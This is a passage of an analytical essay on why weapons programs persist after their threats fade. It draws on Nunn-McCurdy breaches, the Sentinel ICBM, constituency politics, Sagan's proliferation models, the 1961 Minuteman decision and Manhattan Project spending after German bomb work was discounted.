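Critical breaches seldom end programs. *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), by Congress's auditors at GAO, counted 39 critical breaches between 1997 and 2009. The Pentagon declined to certify only two programs, the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter and a Navy missile defence system. For 2007 to 2015, the Congressional Research Service counts 24 critical breaches and describes three programs that were cancelled after one: the same helicopter, a new presidential helicopter and a family of Army vehicle radios.

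The rate sometimes looks lower than this. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group POGO, compares four terminations with 37 programs. The 37 are actually breaches, and 13 of them were significant breaches, which carried no presumption of termination. One of the four cancellations that the Congressional Research Service describes also took place in 2001, before the period in question.

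Even a rate of one in eight does not show that sunk costs kept the other programs going. Twenty of the 37 breaches came during production, when the government had already paid for most of the development and could buy finished weapons with the remaining money, so many of these programs may have passed the forward-looking test. The secretary who makes the decision also heads the department that runs the program, so this is not the separation of roles that Dunegan tested.

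Some programs have also ended despite heavy spending, though they should have been among the safest if money already spent were decisive. The Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter breached the limits in 2007 and again in 2008, when the Army gave it up. The vehicle radios breached the limits in 2007 and 2011, and the Pentagon later cancelled them. GAO lists five other programs that the Pentagon ended at some point after a breach, including the Comanche helicopter, though it could not say whether the breach was the reason. The Navy's A-12 attack aircraft was cancelled in 1991 after years of work.

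### The Sentinel missile

The largest recent test of the law is the Sentinel, the Air Force's planned replacement for the Minuteman III ICBM. Russia still has a large nuclear arsenal, so the threat behind the program remains, and the case shows how officials respond to soaring costs rather than to the loss of an enemy. According to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026), the Air Force first expected to pay about $77.7 billion. By January 2024, when the Pentagon declared a critical breach, the projected cost had risen to about $160 billion, largely because of the cost of building silos and launch centres across the Great Plains.

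In July 2024 the Pentagon decided that the missile was too important to national security to cancel. It withdrew the program's 2020 approval for full development, known as Milestone B, and ordered a restructuring. Its new cost estimate was $140.9 billion, still 81% above the original.

Sunk costs are a poor explanation for that decision. The missile had not flown, and most of the spending on silos and production lay ahead, so the government could still have avoided most of the cost. Cancelling the missile would have meant keeping the Minuteman III in service or doing without land-based missiles, and the Pentagon defended the program by arguing that the country needed it, rather than by pointing to the money already spent.

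The argument from past spending will become easier to make as the work goes on. In *Delivering deterrence* (2026), a February statement, the U.S. Air Force promised a new Milestone B decision by the end of the year and a first operational capability in the early 2030s. It also said that it and its contractors had kept working on the Sentinel missile and its launch systems throughout the restructuring. In the same month, GAO put the cost at $141 billion or more and the first flight in March 2028, about four years late. Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026) reports that GAO also warned that the old missiles might have to serve until 2050, 14 years longer than planned.

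The Air Force has kept spending on the Sentinel missile without a finished new cost estimate. Defense Daily's *Sentinel Cost Estimate To Be Provided This Summer* reports that General Dale White, who oversees the program, told senators the estimate would be complete by the summer of 2026. It was still not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. That month the Air Force finished stacking an inert test missile and said that flight tests would begin in 2027 (Stassis, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*).

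The restructured program now calls for entirely new silos because the Sentinel is larger than the missile it replaces. Hadley (2026), in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, reports that the Air Force may have to buy land for 120 of them. On 2 December the missile's builder, Northrop Grumman, announced that the Air Force had approved the 2027 flight tests. Interfax's report on the announcement, *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*, mentions no new Milestone B decision. Each month of work before that decision reduces the remaining cost, so finishing looks like a better bargain than it did when the Pentagon certified the program in 2024, unless the new cost estimate rises faster than the work gets done.

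## The third explanation: institutions and constituencies that depend on the program

An engineer who understands sunk costs may still fight to save the missile she works on, because her salary depends on the money still to be spent. The officer who expects to command it, the company that builds it and the senator whose state has the factory may fight for it too. The institutional explanation centres on this constituency. None of them has to lie or take a bribe. In his January 1961 warning about the "military-industrial complex", President Dwight Eisenhower spoke of "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought", according to the encyclopedia entry *Military-Industrial Complex*.

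### Who gains and who pays

Suppose a weapon that no longer has a purpose costs $1 billion a year and employs 5,000 people. That is less than $7 a year for each of 150 million taxpayers, and hardly anyone will write to a legislator to save $7. The 5,000 employees could lose their jobs, so they will write, and their union and employer will help them.

Legislators face a similar imbalance. The average district in the House of Representatives pays 1/435 of the cost, or $2.3 million. A district that receives $100 million of the work gains far more than it pays, but it has only one vote. A contractor can win more votes by spreading the subcontracts across more districts, though each district then gains less. If the work goes to 218 districts, a bare majority, each receives about $4.6 million. If half of that only replaces wages that people would have earned elsewhere, the remaining gain about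 equals the district's share of the cost. Spreading the work still wins political support because voters notice a local factory but not their share of the cost.

Lockheed spread production of its F-35 fighter across 35 states, according to Dollars & Sense's *Military Spending in the Swampland*, a critical account of military contracting. Those states elect 70 of the 100 senators. The company claimed that the project supported 146,000 jobs, but this figure includes indirect employment, and the company had an incentive to make it large. Some of the spread would probably have occurred without a political motive, because a complicated aircraft needs many specialised suppliers.

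Political scientists call the alliance behind such a program an "iron triangle". A military service wants the weapon and needs money for it. Legislators on the relevant committees control the money and want jobs for their voters. The contractor provides the jobs and needs the orders. None of them gains much by asking whether the enemy still exists. The three are less united than the name suggests, since services compete for the same budget and the Air Force may give up one aircraft to pay for another.

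The same people also supply much of the information about the threat. The Air Force, which helped forecast hundreds of Soviet ICBMs in 1958, would also operate the American missiles built in response. Such forecasts can be sincere, since people who think a threat is trivial rarely become specialists in it. Scientists can benefit too. The Soviet biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov used the military's interest in biology to get money for his field. A government that distrusts experts with a stake in the program can ask outsiders, but they usually know less.

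### Kurth's production lines

The political scientist James Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, sorted the usual explanations for US weapons purchases into four types and tested them on the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. In strategic explanations, the government buys a weapon to deal with a foreign threat. In bureaucratic explanations, it buys the weapon because services and agencies compete for money and missions, in democratic ones because politicians want votes, and in economic ones because of the needs of industry. Only the strategic type requires an enemy, so the other three are versions of the institutional explanation.

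Kurth focused on a version of the economic explanation that concerns particular industries. Under what he called the follow-on imperative, the government gives a company a new contract when its production line would otherwise fall idle. Under the bail-out imperative, it gives work to a company in financial trouble.

Todd describes several successions of this kind in the American aircraft industry. General Dynamics stopped making the B-58 bomber in 1962 and began developing the F-111, also mainly a bomber. LTV built the F-8 fighter until 1966, when the A-7 strike aircraft replaced it on the production lines. At Rockwell, contracts for the Apollo spacecraft made up for a cancelled bomber until 1972, when the company began developing the B-1 bomber and the Space Shuttle. Eugene Gholz and Harvey Sapolsky noticed a similar pattern after 1991, when contractors merged but kept most of their production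 lines open.

The bail-out imperative also has a plausible motive. *The Jetmakers*, a book about the industry, observes that the government wants to avoid the economic damage of a large bankruptcy, and cites a crisis at Lockheed. It adds that a bankruptcy might also eliminate a source of weapons that nobody could replace.

The successions are weaker evidence than they look. Aircraft wear out and become obsolete, so a service that still needs bombers will order new ones at about the time the old line closes, and the company that built the last bomber may well make the best bid for the next. The definition of a follow-on is also unclear. If a spacecraft counts as the follow-on to a bomber, a large company that bids for many kinds of work will nearly always have some new contract starting as an old one ends.

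Even if Kurth was right about the timing, only the production lines survived in these cases. The B-58 and the F-8 went out of production, and their makers and workforces moved on to other projects. A constituency that needs work may not care much which weapon it builds. The follow-on imperative therefore better explains why military spending might stay high after a threat ends than why any one program would continue.

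Kurth himself found the theory "distinctly limited", in the words of his essay's abstract. It did not easily fit MIRV, a system that lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. He thought strategic and bureaucratic explanations more plausible there, and concluded that no single theory was enough. MIRV is an awkward exception because it is a good example of a program that outlived a threat. American officials had defended it largely as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. In 1972 the two countries agreed to restrict those defences severely, but the United States went on deploying MIRV.

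### How often government bodies die

The institutional explanation appeals to people partly because many believe that nothing in government ever closes. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) tested this belief by comparing the federal organisations that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. About 15% of the 1923 organisations had disappeared by 1973, according to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010).

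Kaufman's method made organisations look more durable than they were. An agency that Congress created in 1933 and abolished in 1943 appears in neither of the two years he compared, so he could not count its death. He also looked only at bodies inside the executive departments, which may last longer than independent ones. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided both problems by listing every agency in the official *United States Government Manual* created between 1946 and 1997, apart from advisory bodies and a few other kinds. Of these 426 agencies, 251 (59%) had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis mistakenly gives the share as 62%, but *Bureaucratic Deaths*, Wilson Quarterly's summary of the study, gives it as 59%.

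| Study | Organisations followed | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Those in executive departments in 1923, checked in 1973 | About 15% |
| Lewis | 426 agencies that began in 1946–97, checked at the end of 1997 | 59% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal organisations that began in 1933–36, checked in 2007 | 75% |

Many of these agencies survived in part. Lewis counted an agency as dead if its name, location and functions had all changed, even when its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. For instance, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it gave the remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation, so the mission continued, as it did with the small ICBM.

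Lewis also estimated that an agency's risk of ending in any given year was about two-thirds higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it began. The risk more than tripled if one party had controlled the whole government at the agency's start and the other party controlled it now. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found much the same for federal domestic programs. Congress often ended or restructured them, and was most likely to do so when its partisan make-up differed greatly from that of the Congress that created them.

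One of Lewis's less noticed results is harder to reconcile with the institutional explanation. If constituencies protect agencies, large agencies should survive better than small ones, since they employ and serve more people. But agencies with their own line in the federal budget, his main measure of size, survived only slightly better than the others, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. Measuring size by an agency's first budget gave no clearer result. Both are crude measures of a constituency, because a small agency can have committed supporters.

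Some organisations also ended at about the time their purpose did. Among the New Deal bodies that Boin and colleagues studied, the eight relief organisations, which dealt with the Depression emergency, lasted an average of 8.1 years, compared with 31.3 for the rest. Democratic presidents and Congresses abolished 83% of the New Deal bodies that ended, so partisan opponents were not responsible for most of the closures. Boin and colleagues also give examples of organisations that outlasted their purpose, such as the Federal Helium Reserve. The government set it up in the 1920s to supply airships, and Congress did not vote to eliminate it until the mid-1990s, long after the airships had gone.

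Usefulness may matter less than any of these patterns suggest. James, Petrovsky and colleagues followed British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created.

These studies rule out the simplest version of the institutional explanation, in which a program survives just because it belongs to a government. Anyone who attributes a program's survival to a constituency therefore has to identify that constituency and show what it did. However, none of the studies measured weapons programs, which may be harder to end because large private contractors support them, or easier to end because Congress has to vote new money for them each year.

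### How legislators vote

If local contracts influence legislators' votes, a member whose district builds a bomber should support it more often than a colleague with the same general views whose district does not. Most research, including James Lindsay's 1990 study of votes on strategic weapons, has found that ideology matters much more than local economic interests in votes on foreign and defence policy. These findings suggest that a conservative from a district without a contract is more likely to support a new missile than a liberal from a district with one. *Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* acknowledges that this is the majority finding but disputes it.

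*Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* argues that earlier researchers defined economic interests too narrowly, counting what a district earned by supplying the military but not its stake in the wider goals of national security policy. A port that depends on foreign trade, for example, might favour a strong navy even if it builds no ships. The criticism is reasonable, but it lends little support to the iron triangle explanation, which depends on what districts earn from supplying the military.

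A better defence of the triangle is that a small influence can still decide a close vote. Suppose 205 members of the House support a bomber out of conviction, 210 oppose it out of conviction, and the other 20 support it because their districts build parts of it. Ideology explains more than 95% of the votes, but the bomber passes because of the contracts. Roll calls can also hide the effect of subcontracts when they reach nearly every district, because there are few members without a contract to compare against. And much of the bargaining happens in committee, before most members vote.

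Ideology is also hard to measure. Researchers usually infer it from a member's other votes, but a member from a shipbuilding town may vote for all kinds of military spending partly because of the shipyard. Some votes that look like conviction would then indirectly reflect local interest. Even so, the research suggests that contracts alone are unlikely to sustain a program that most legislators think is useless.

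### Telling a constituency from a precaution

Prudence and constituencies predict different outcomes only when military value and political support come apart:

| Military value after the threat ends | Constituency | If prudence decides | If constituencies decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | Continues | Continues |
| High | Weak | Continues | Ends |
| Low | Strong | Ends | Continues |
| Low | Weak | Ends | Ends |

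Ideally, a historian would compare what happened to two programs of equal military value, one with factories in thirty states and the other with a single laboratory. The B-2, which survived at reduced scale, and the small ICBM, which did not survive, offer an imperfect comparison. The two weapons did different jobs, and the bomber was already in production while the missile was still in development, so sunk costs or the forward-looking rule could also explain the different outcomes. The historian also needs an estimate of military value from someone outside the constituency, preferably made before anyone proposed a cancellation.

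Arguments about the "industrial base", the companies and skilled workers able to make weapons, are especially hard to classify, because a prudent concern can also serve a contractor's interests. Heritage Foundation's *Maintaining the Superiority of America's Defense Industrial Base* warns about losing skilled workers, a worry any contractor would like Congress to share. In 2009, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed to stop buying the F-22 fighter, Senator Joseph Lieberman argued that "our industrial base will suffer a major blow" before production of the newer F-35 reached its full rate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The State of the Arsenal* points out that his state, Connecticut, was home to Pratt & Whitney, which made the engines for both aircraft. Production of the F-22 ended despite his argument.

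Lieberman may have been right even though his home state had factories to protect. The Pentagon told Congress in a report that spring that it had no plans for a fighter to follow the F-22, so people without such an interest also had reason to worry about losing skills. A fairer test of the argument is how its supporters respond to a cheaper way of preserving the same skills, such as the small core of re-entry vehicle specialists that the Pentagon asked to keep in 1995. Someone worried about a future enemy should welcome the saving, so insisting on the full production line suggests a concern for the factory.

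## The fourth explanation: the threat was never the only purpose

Someone who insists on keeping the full production line may have no factory to protect, but may want the weapon itself for a purpose that has little to do with the publicly named enemy. If General Groves really said in 1944 that the atomic bomb was meant to subdue the Soviets, he apparently wanted an advantage over a different rival. Other sponsors want prestige or bargaining power, or want to find out whether the weapon can be made. These sponsors still want the program after the named enemy is gone, although they can no longer use that enemy to justify it.

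J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, described the technical motive at his 1954 security clearance hearing: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." He said people argue about what to do with it only after it works, and that this had been true of the atomic bomb. If he was right, news about Germany would have made little difference to many of the physicists. But he was speaking nine years after the war, in a discussion of the hydrogen bomb. Even if curiosity kept the physicists working, it hardly explains why the government kept paying for the factories.

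### Three models of why states want the bomb

Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, sorted the possible motives into three models. In the security model, a state builds the bomb to protect itself from a foreign threat, usually another state's bomb. The Soviet Union is the clearest example. In August 1945, after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin reportedly told the leaders of the Soviet project that the balance had been destroyed and demanded a bomb as quickly as possible. A government with only this motive should lose interest in the bomb once it feels safe.

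In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves people inside the country, such as nuclear scientists, officers and politicians. This mostly restates the institutional explanation, but it also covers leaders who want popularity more than a budget. Sagan's example is India, which tested a nuclear device in May 1974. After its rival China tested one in 1964, India neither hurried to build its own nor looked hard for a nuclear protector, though a frightened government would have done one or the other. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi decided on the test with a few advisers and nuclear scientists. The defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the test, and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Gandhi was in political trouble amid a recession and riots. Her support rose by a third in the month after the test, though the pollsters gave some of the credit to her handling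 of a rail strike. Sagan concedes that nobody has firm evidence of why she approved the test.

In the norms model, leaders want the bomb because they believe a great power ought to have one, much as the leaders of a small new state may believe it ought to have an airline. Sagan's example is France, which began secret weapons research in December 1954 and approved money for a prototype in May 1955. Both decisions came before the Suez crisis of 1956, when Soviet and American pressure forced France to abandon an invasion of Egypt. France is usually said to have built the bomb because it feared the Soviet Union and had stopped trusting American protection, especially after that crisis. But Britain already had the bomb in 1956 and had to withdraw from Egypt as well. Sagan also lists seven other European countries, including West Germany, Italy and Sweden, that could have built a bomb and had similar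 reasons to fear Moscow, but did not build one.

He concludes that, on this view, deterring the Soviet Union was "a justification, and never the primary purpose" of the French arsenal. That would help explain why France was so reluctant to stop nuclear testing in the mid-1990s, several years after the Soviet Union collapsed, although French officials also gave warhead safety and modernisation as reasons for testing.

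Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, replies that security concerns influence domestic politics and norms, so models based on those two factors cannot replace the security model. France can also support his argument, since a bomb presumably gives a country standing largely because other countries fear it.

### Dating the other purpose

To tell an original second purpose from a new rationale, a historian can ask whether it was on record before the threat ended, and who held it. The date matters because people have no reason to invent a new rationale until they expect to lose the old one. It also matters who held the purpose, since almost any motive can be found somewhere in a large government. A junior planner's note that a new missile would impress neighbouring countries shows only that the idea existed. The idea helps explain the program's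 survival if the people who could have ended the program shared it, or needed the support of others who did.

Asking the same questions can show that a program began before the threat used to justify it. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had built its six atomic bombs in response to Soviet expansion in southern Africa and the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola from 1975. But according to Sagan, South Africa's Atomic Energy Board began preliminary research in 1971 on the authority of the minister of mines, and it tested a non-nuclear scale model in May 1974. The prime minister approved a small number of devices later that year.

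South African scientists maintain that they originally wanted nuclear explosives for peaceful uses such as mining. They have an obvious reason to say so, but the first device was too large for an aircraft to deliver, which supports their account. The military strategy was to reveal or test a bomb if Soviet-backed forces attacked, in the hope of shocking the United States into helping. Sagan thinks South Africa developed this strategy later to make use of devices it already had, in which case bargaining power was not an original purpose either.

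### The missile gap

The American ICBM build-up is much better documented. A declassified CIA history (1975) dates the missile-gap controversy from a 1957 intelligence estimate, which analysts drafted after the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM and launched the first satellites. The analysts came to fear for America's bomber bases. A 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate* in the State Department's collection set out several possible Soviet missile programs, and under the two larger ones the Soviets would have had enough missiles to threaten those bases by the start of 1961.

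The agencies disagreed widely about the numbers. The 1960 forecasts below come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The later figures come from the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), the agencies' joint assessment that September.

| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
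| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

*Are you really in a race?* dates Ellsberg's figure of four Soviet missiles to June 1961, but the estimate issued that month was only sharply reduced in the joint estimate that replaced it, which the State Department's complete text dates to 21 September. The agencies' range was 10 to 25, and its low end allowed that the Soviets might be able to fire only a token salvo from "a few launchers", so Ellsberg's four is close to their lowest case. The United States had 36 Atlas and 6 Titan missiles in mid-1961, so it was ahead on either count. Only the Air Force's figure still put the Soviets ahead, by a small margin.

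The joint forecast was also largely accurate. The Soviets had 105 to 120 launchers in operation in October 1963, according to a later *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department.

### How the plan reached 1,000 Minutemen

Two days after the September estimate, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had a missile plan ready for President Kennedy. The National Security Archive's copy, *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961), is dated 23 September. The United States had no Minuteman missiles in service yet, but the State Department's text of the plan, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, calls for 900 in hardened silos and 100 mobile ones by mid-1967.

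By mid-1964, he would have had 849 ICBMs of all types. McNamara pointed out that this would match the Soviet force even if the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast came true. But the joint estimate implied that the Soviets would have only about 275 launchers by then, even if they reached the top of the estimated range in mid-1963 and then added 150 a year, the highest rate the agencies thought feasible.

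McNamara had been arguing for a large force since well before the September estimate. In early 1961, in his first weeks in office, he heard a briefing based on a study that found 200 submarine-launched Polaris missiles would be enough to deter a Soviet attack. Shapley writes in *Promise and Power*, her biography of McNamara, that he took the advice of RAND analysts and decided the country needed more than this minimum. Lemnitzer (1961), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave another reason in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, August 7*. He thought it important to keep a production base so that the United States could expand the Minuteman force quickly.

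McNamara then sent a draft of his plan to the Air Force on 29 August. Three days before the new estimate, the Air Force's chief of staff, General Curtis LeMay, objected that the cuts below what the services wanted were unjustified. In *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, LeMay (1961) also complained that McNamara rejected "minimum deterrence" but proposed a force that largely contradicted that rejection. His complaint shows that McNamara had rejected a minimum force before the agencies revised their figures.

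In the version of 23 September, McNamara gave two reasons for rejecting a minimum force. If deterrence failed, the United States should be able to strike Soviet bases and missile sites to limit further damage to itself. A minimum force would also make a U.S. nuclear response to an attack on American allies less likely, and so would do less to deter such an attack. He added that the United States should not let itself be "seriously out-numbered" in ICBMs, and that the capacity to produce more than 60 Minutemen a month would allow it to build more if the Soviets surprised it.

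This version still credited the Soviets with 25 to 50 launchers, so McNamara's staff had probably not worked the new estimate into it. The request did not change, which is a better sign of how McNamara reacted. On 2 October an aide, Major Smith, summarised it for General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 2* lists the same purchases and gives the same argument against minimum deterrence.

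The aim of limiting damage in a war therefore passes both parts of the test. It was on record before the estimate, and the man who proposed the number had that aim. Of McNamara's reasons, only the fear of being outnumbered depended on the Soviets having more missiles or being about to get them.

But this purpose explains a force of more than 200 missiles better than it explains 1,000 Minutemen. McNamara's list of targets for 1967 included 400 to 1,100 hardened Soviet missile sites, although he admitted there was no evidence that the Soviets were hardening any. A lower forecast of Soviet missiles should have shortened the list. In his middle case for that year, the planned American force, including bombers and submarines, would destroy 94% of Soviet bomber bases but only 7% of the hardened missile sites.

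Prudence explains part of the rest. The September estimate removed the gap, but the agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs, and they counted 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. McNamara, however, was confident he would detect a larger Soviet build-up in time to respond, even though he expected new Minutemen to take about 26 months from order to deployment. He could therefore have ordered fewer missiles and waited.

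Rivalry between the services probably pushed up the number of Minutemen. The Air Force wanted 2,600 by 1967, so 1,000 was a deep cut. For the 1963 budget, it asked for 600 in silos and no Polaris missiles, while the Navy asked for 160 Polaris missiles and none of the Air Force's new air-launched Skybolts. Sagan observes that even scholars who emphasize security accept that bureaucratic battles may decide whether a state builds 500 ICBMs or 1,000. The Minuteman plan looks like such a case. McNamara's strategy ruled out a very small force, but his disputes with the services may have influenced the final figure as much as any calculation about Soviet targets.

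### The objection that a motive can always be found

A sceptic can object that a historian with enough files will find a second purpose for any program. Sagan argues that supporters of the security model often start from a decision to build the bomb and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. A historian could make the same mistake with prestige or party politics.

A proposed motive can fail the test. Oppenheimer's remark fails as evidence about the atomic bomb because he made it long after Germany's defeat and was not paying for the project. South Africa's stated reason is also weak, since work began years before Cuban troops arrived in Angola. Historians can also look at what officials did, which is harder to revise later than what they said. For example, a prime minister who wanted a bomb mainly for defence would probably have consulted her defence minister.

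The date to use in the test is uncertain, because officials often begin to doubt a threat before anyone confirms that it has gone. In May 1961 the CIA warned in briefing notes that a review might lower the estimates, and Army and Navy intelligence had expected far fewer Soviet missiles all along. McNamara may therefore have written his August draft expecting the gap to disappear. It is safer to use the date of the first serious doubts, so the RAND advice of early 1961 is better evidence than the draft, though not conclusive.

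Records can also be missing. De Klerk's government burned the South African program's plans, its design documents and the history of its decisions before announcing that the program had existed, so finding nothing in that archive proves little. McNamara's Pentagon, however, kept its drafts and the generals' objections to them. If nobody in those records had argued for more than a minimum force until after September 1961, a historian would have good reason to call that argument an excuse.

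## The Manhattan Project after the German threat faded

The leaders of the Manhattan Project left letters and minutes that show what they knew about Germany and when, and accounts that show what they spent afterwards. At the start they knew almost nothing. As the work neared the pilot-plant stage, President Roosevelt's chief science adviser, Vannevar Bush, wrote in *Bush’s Letter to Roosevelt* that the two sides might be in a race. He admitted that he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program" and had taken no definite steps to find out.

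### What the leaders knew about Germany

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had seen no intelligence from Germany, and the warning helped him argue for faster work on his own program. But his guess was reasonable, because scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and German physicists saw the same possibilities as the Americans. At about the time Compton wrote, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare.

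British intelligence was the first to conclude, by the end of 1943, that the German bomb work was going nowhere, and it told the Americans. The British had a spy in Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud, and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. They could also easily keep track of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, which would have been odd if he were running a secret crash program. A Federation of American Scientists newsletter dates the British conclusion to as early as the summer of 1943. In its account, the British adviser Michael Perrin took Groves aside to tell him, and Groves replied, "Well, you may be right, but I don't believe you."

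In January 1944, Groves wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, Britain's senior military representative in Washington, agreeing that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon. But he called the British evidence "indirect and negative". He would not disregard the danger until someone explained away German scientists' early interest and the reports that Germany had enough raw material.

The demand was reasonable, but Groves was better placed than almost anyone to judge whether Germany could hide a bomb program. His own project employed 125,000 people by that June, and Germany would have had to build something similar under Allied bombing. The Germans could have avoided building on that scale only by discovering a much easier way to make bomb material, a possibility that Oppenheimer never ruled out.

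Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, seems to have become less worried in the spring of 1944. In February he told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same people that "in the early part of this effort we had been in a serious race". Bush, who was also there, added that the Allies were probably well ahead now that they were bombing German industry heavily. Neither man said that Germany had no program, and Stimson's change of tense may reflect American progress as much as news from Europe. But he was now citing the threat of a German bomb to defend money already spent.

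### How the Alsos mission reached its conclusion

To get better evidence, the Americans sent scientists into Europe behind the advancing armies. In 1943, General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, set out the plan for what became the Alsos mission (Quinn, 2014, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). Groves chose the scientists, with Bush's approval. Colonel Boris Pash commanded the soldiers, and the physicist Samuel Goudsmit led the scientists.

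Goudsmit's group studied the available material to identify people and places worth investigating. Pash's soldiers then went to seize them, on four occasions ahead of the combat units. The soldiers knew nothing about the Manhattan Project, so they could not reveal it if captured. Once an area was reasonably safe, the scientists came forward to question prisoners and inspect laboratories. The Americans also tested river water for radioactivity. Goudsmit later said the mission succeeded because his team arrived before anyone could remove documents or prepare witnesses.

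The scientists made their most important discovery in Strasbourg in November 1944, when they went through the private papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German physicist. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Its reactor research was also far behind. The papers were better evidence than the British had, because they showed directly how far the work had got and Weizsäcker would probably have known about a bomb program.

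Goudsmit later called the Strasbourg documents "irrefutable", but at the time he wanted confirmation. Groves also waited for confirmation until the Allies had seized the remaining German materials and scientists in the spring of 1945. According to FAS, he maintained even after Strasbourg that without "positive knowledge to the contrary" he had to assume a full German effort. By then, scientists he had picked himself had given him something close to that knowledge.

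Prudence explains the search well, since leaders unconcerned about a German bomb would have had less reason to send physicists to the front. But the mission also served other purposes. Quinn reports that it took more than 80 tons of critical material from a French arsenal without telling the French government, and removed radium from a German town the night before Soviet troops were due to occupy it. If prudence also explained the bomb project, the project should have shrunk as uncertainty about a German bomb diminished. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, there was no German bomb left to guard against.

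### From Germany to Japan

The project's leaders had discussed Japanese targets two years earlier. The *Minutes of Meetings* of the Military Policy Committee, the small group that oversaw the project, record that on 5 May 1943 its members generally favored dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet in the harbor of Truk, in the Pacific. General Wilhelm Styer suggested Tokyo, but others preferred a target in deep water, where a bomb that failed to explode would be hard to salvage. The committee chose the Japanese because it thought the Germans would be more likely to learn something from a dud.

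In April 1945 Groves told Stimson that the bomb's target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Arjun Makhijani, who studied the targeting records, found fragmentary evidence for this. The project chose the B-29 to carry the bomb in the second half of 1943, although the Army never intended to use that aircraft in Europe. He found no plans to use the bomb against Germany. The scientists knew nothing of this. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani that until Germany surrendered he had thought it was the first target.

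Still, Groves's "always" is probably too strong. Makhijani himself regards the discussion of Truk as speculative, since the bomb was still far off. The committee avoided a German target because it took German physicists seriously, so at that stage its members could fear a German bomb and plan to attack Japan at the same time. Seven weeks later Bush, who had attended the meeting, told Roosevelt that "our emphasis on the program would shift" if they were thinking of using the bomb against Japan instead of Germany. He is unlikely to have said this if they had already settled on Japan.

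The B-29 may also have been chosen because it was American. When Groves suggested the British Lancaster as a backup in March 1944, General Henry Arnold, commander of the Army Air Forces, insisted that an American aircraft carry the bomb.

The record becomes clearer in September 1944, when Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and agreed that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". This was two months before Strasbourg but well after the British report and Stimson's change of tense. The project's purpose seems to have shifted gradually as the German threat faded, so Japan was not the settled target from the beginning, and officials did not invent it as an excuse after Goudsmit's discovery.

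### Spending and employment by date

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) charts the workforce month by month, and a comment by Stan Norris below the article reproduces monthly spending figures from the official history. Adding up those figures shows how much money was still to be spent each time the project's leaders learned something about Germany. The last column stops at the end of July 1945, just before the bombing of Hiroshima.

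| End of month | What had happened | Spent so far ($ million) | Still to spend before Hiroshima ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1943 | The committee was about to discuss Japanese targets | 40 | 1,672 |
| December 1943 | The British had concluded that Germany had no serious program | 361 | 1,350 |
| June 1944 | Stimson had spoken of the race in the past tense | 807 | 904 |
| November 1944 | Goudsmit had read the Strasbourg papers | 1,226 | 485 |
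| April 1945 | Germany was about to surrender | 1,540 | 171 |
| July 1945 | The first test had succeeded | 1,711 | 0 |

The project had spent $1.91 billion by the end of 1945, about $684 million (36%) of it after November 1944. With the usual round total of $2 billion, which includes some spending from 1946, the amount after November 1944 is about $774 million. The War Department may have been working from different figures. It told a House subcommittee in February 1945 that it had spent $1.2 billion, but the official history puts the total at nearly $1.4 billion by the end of January.

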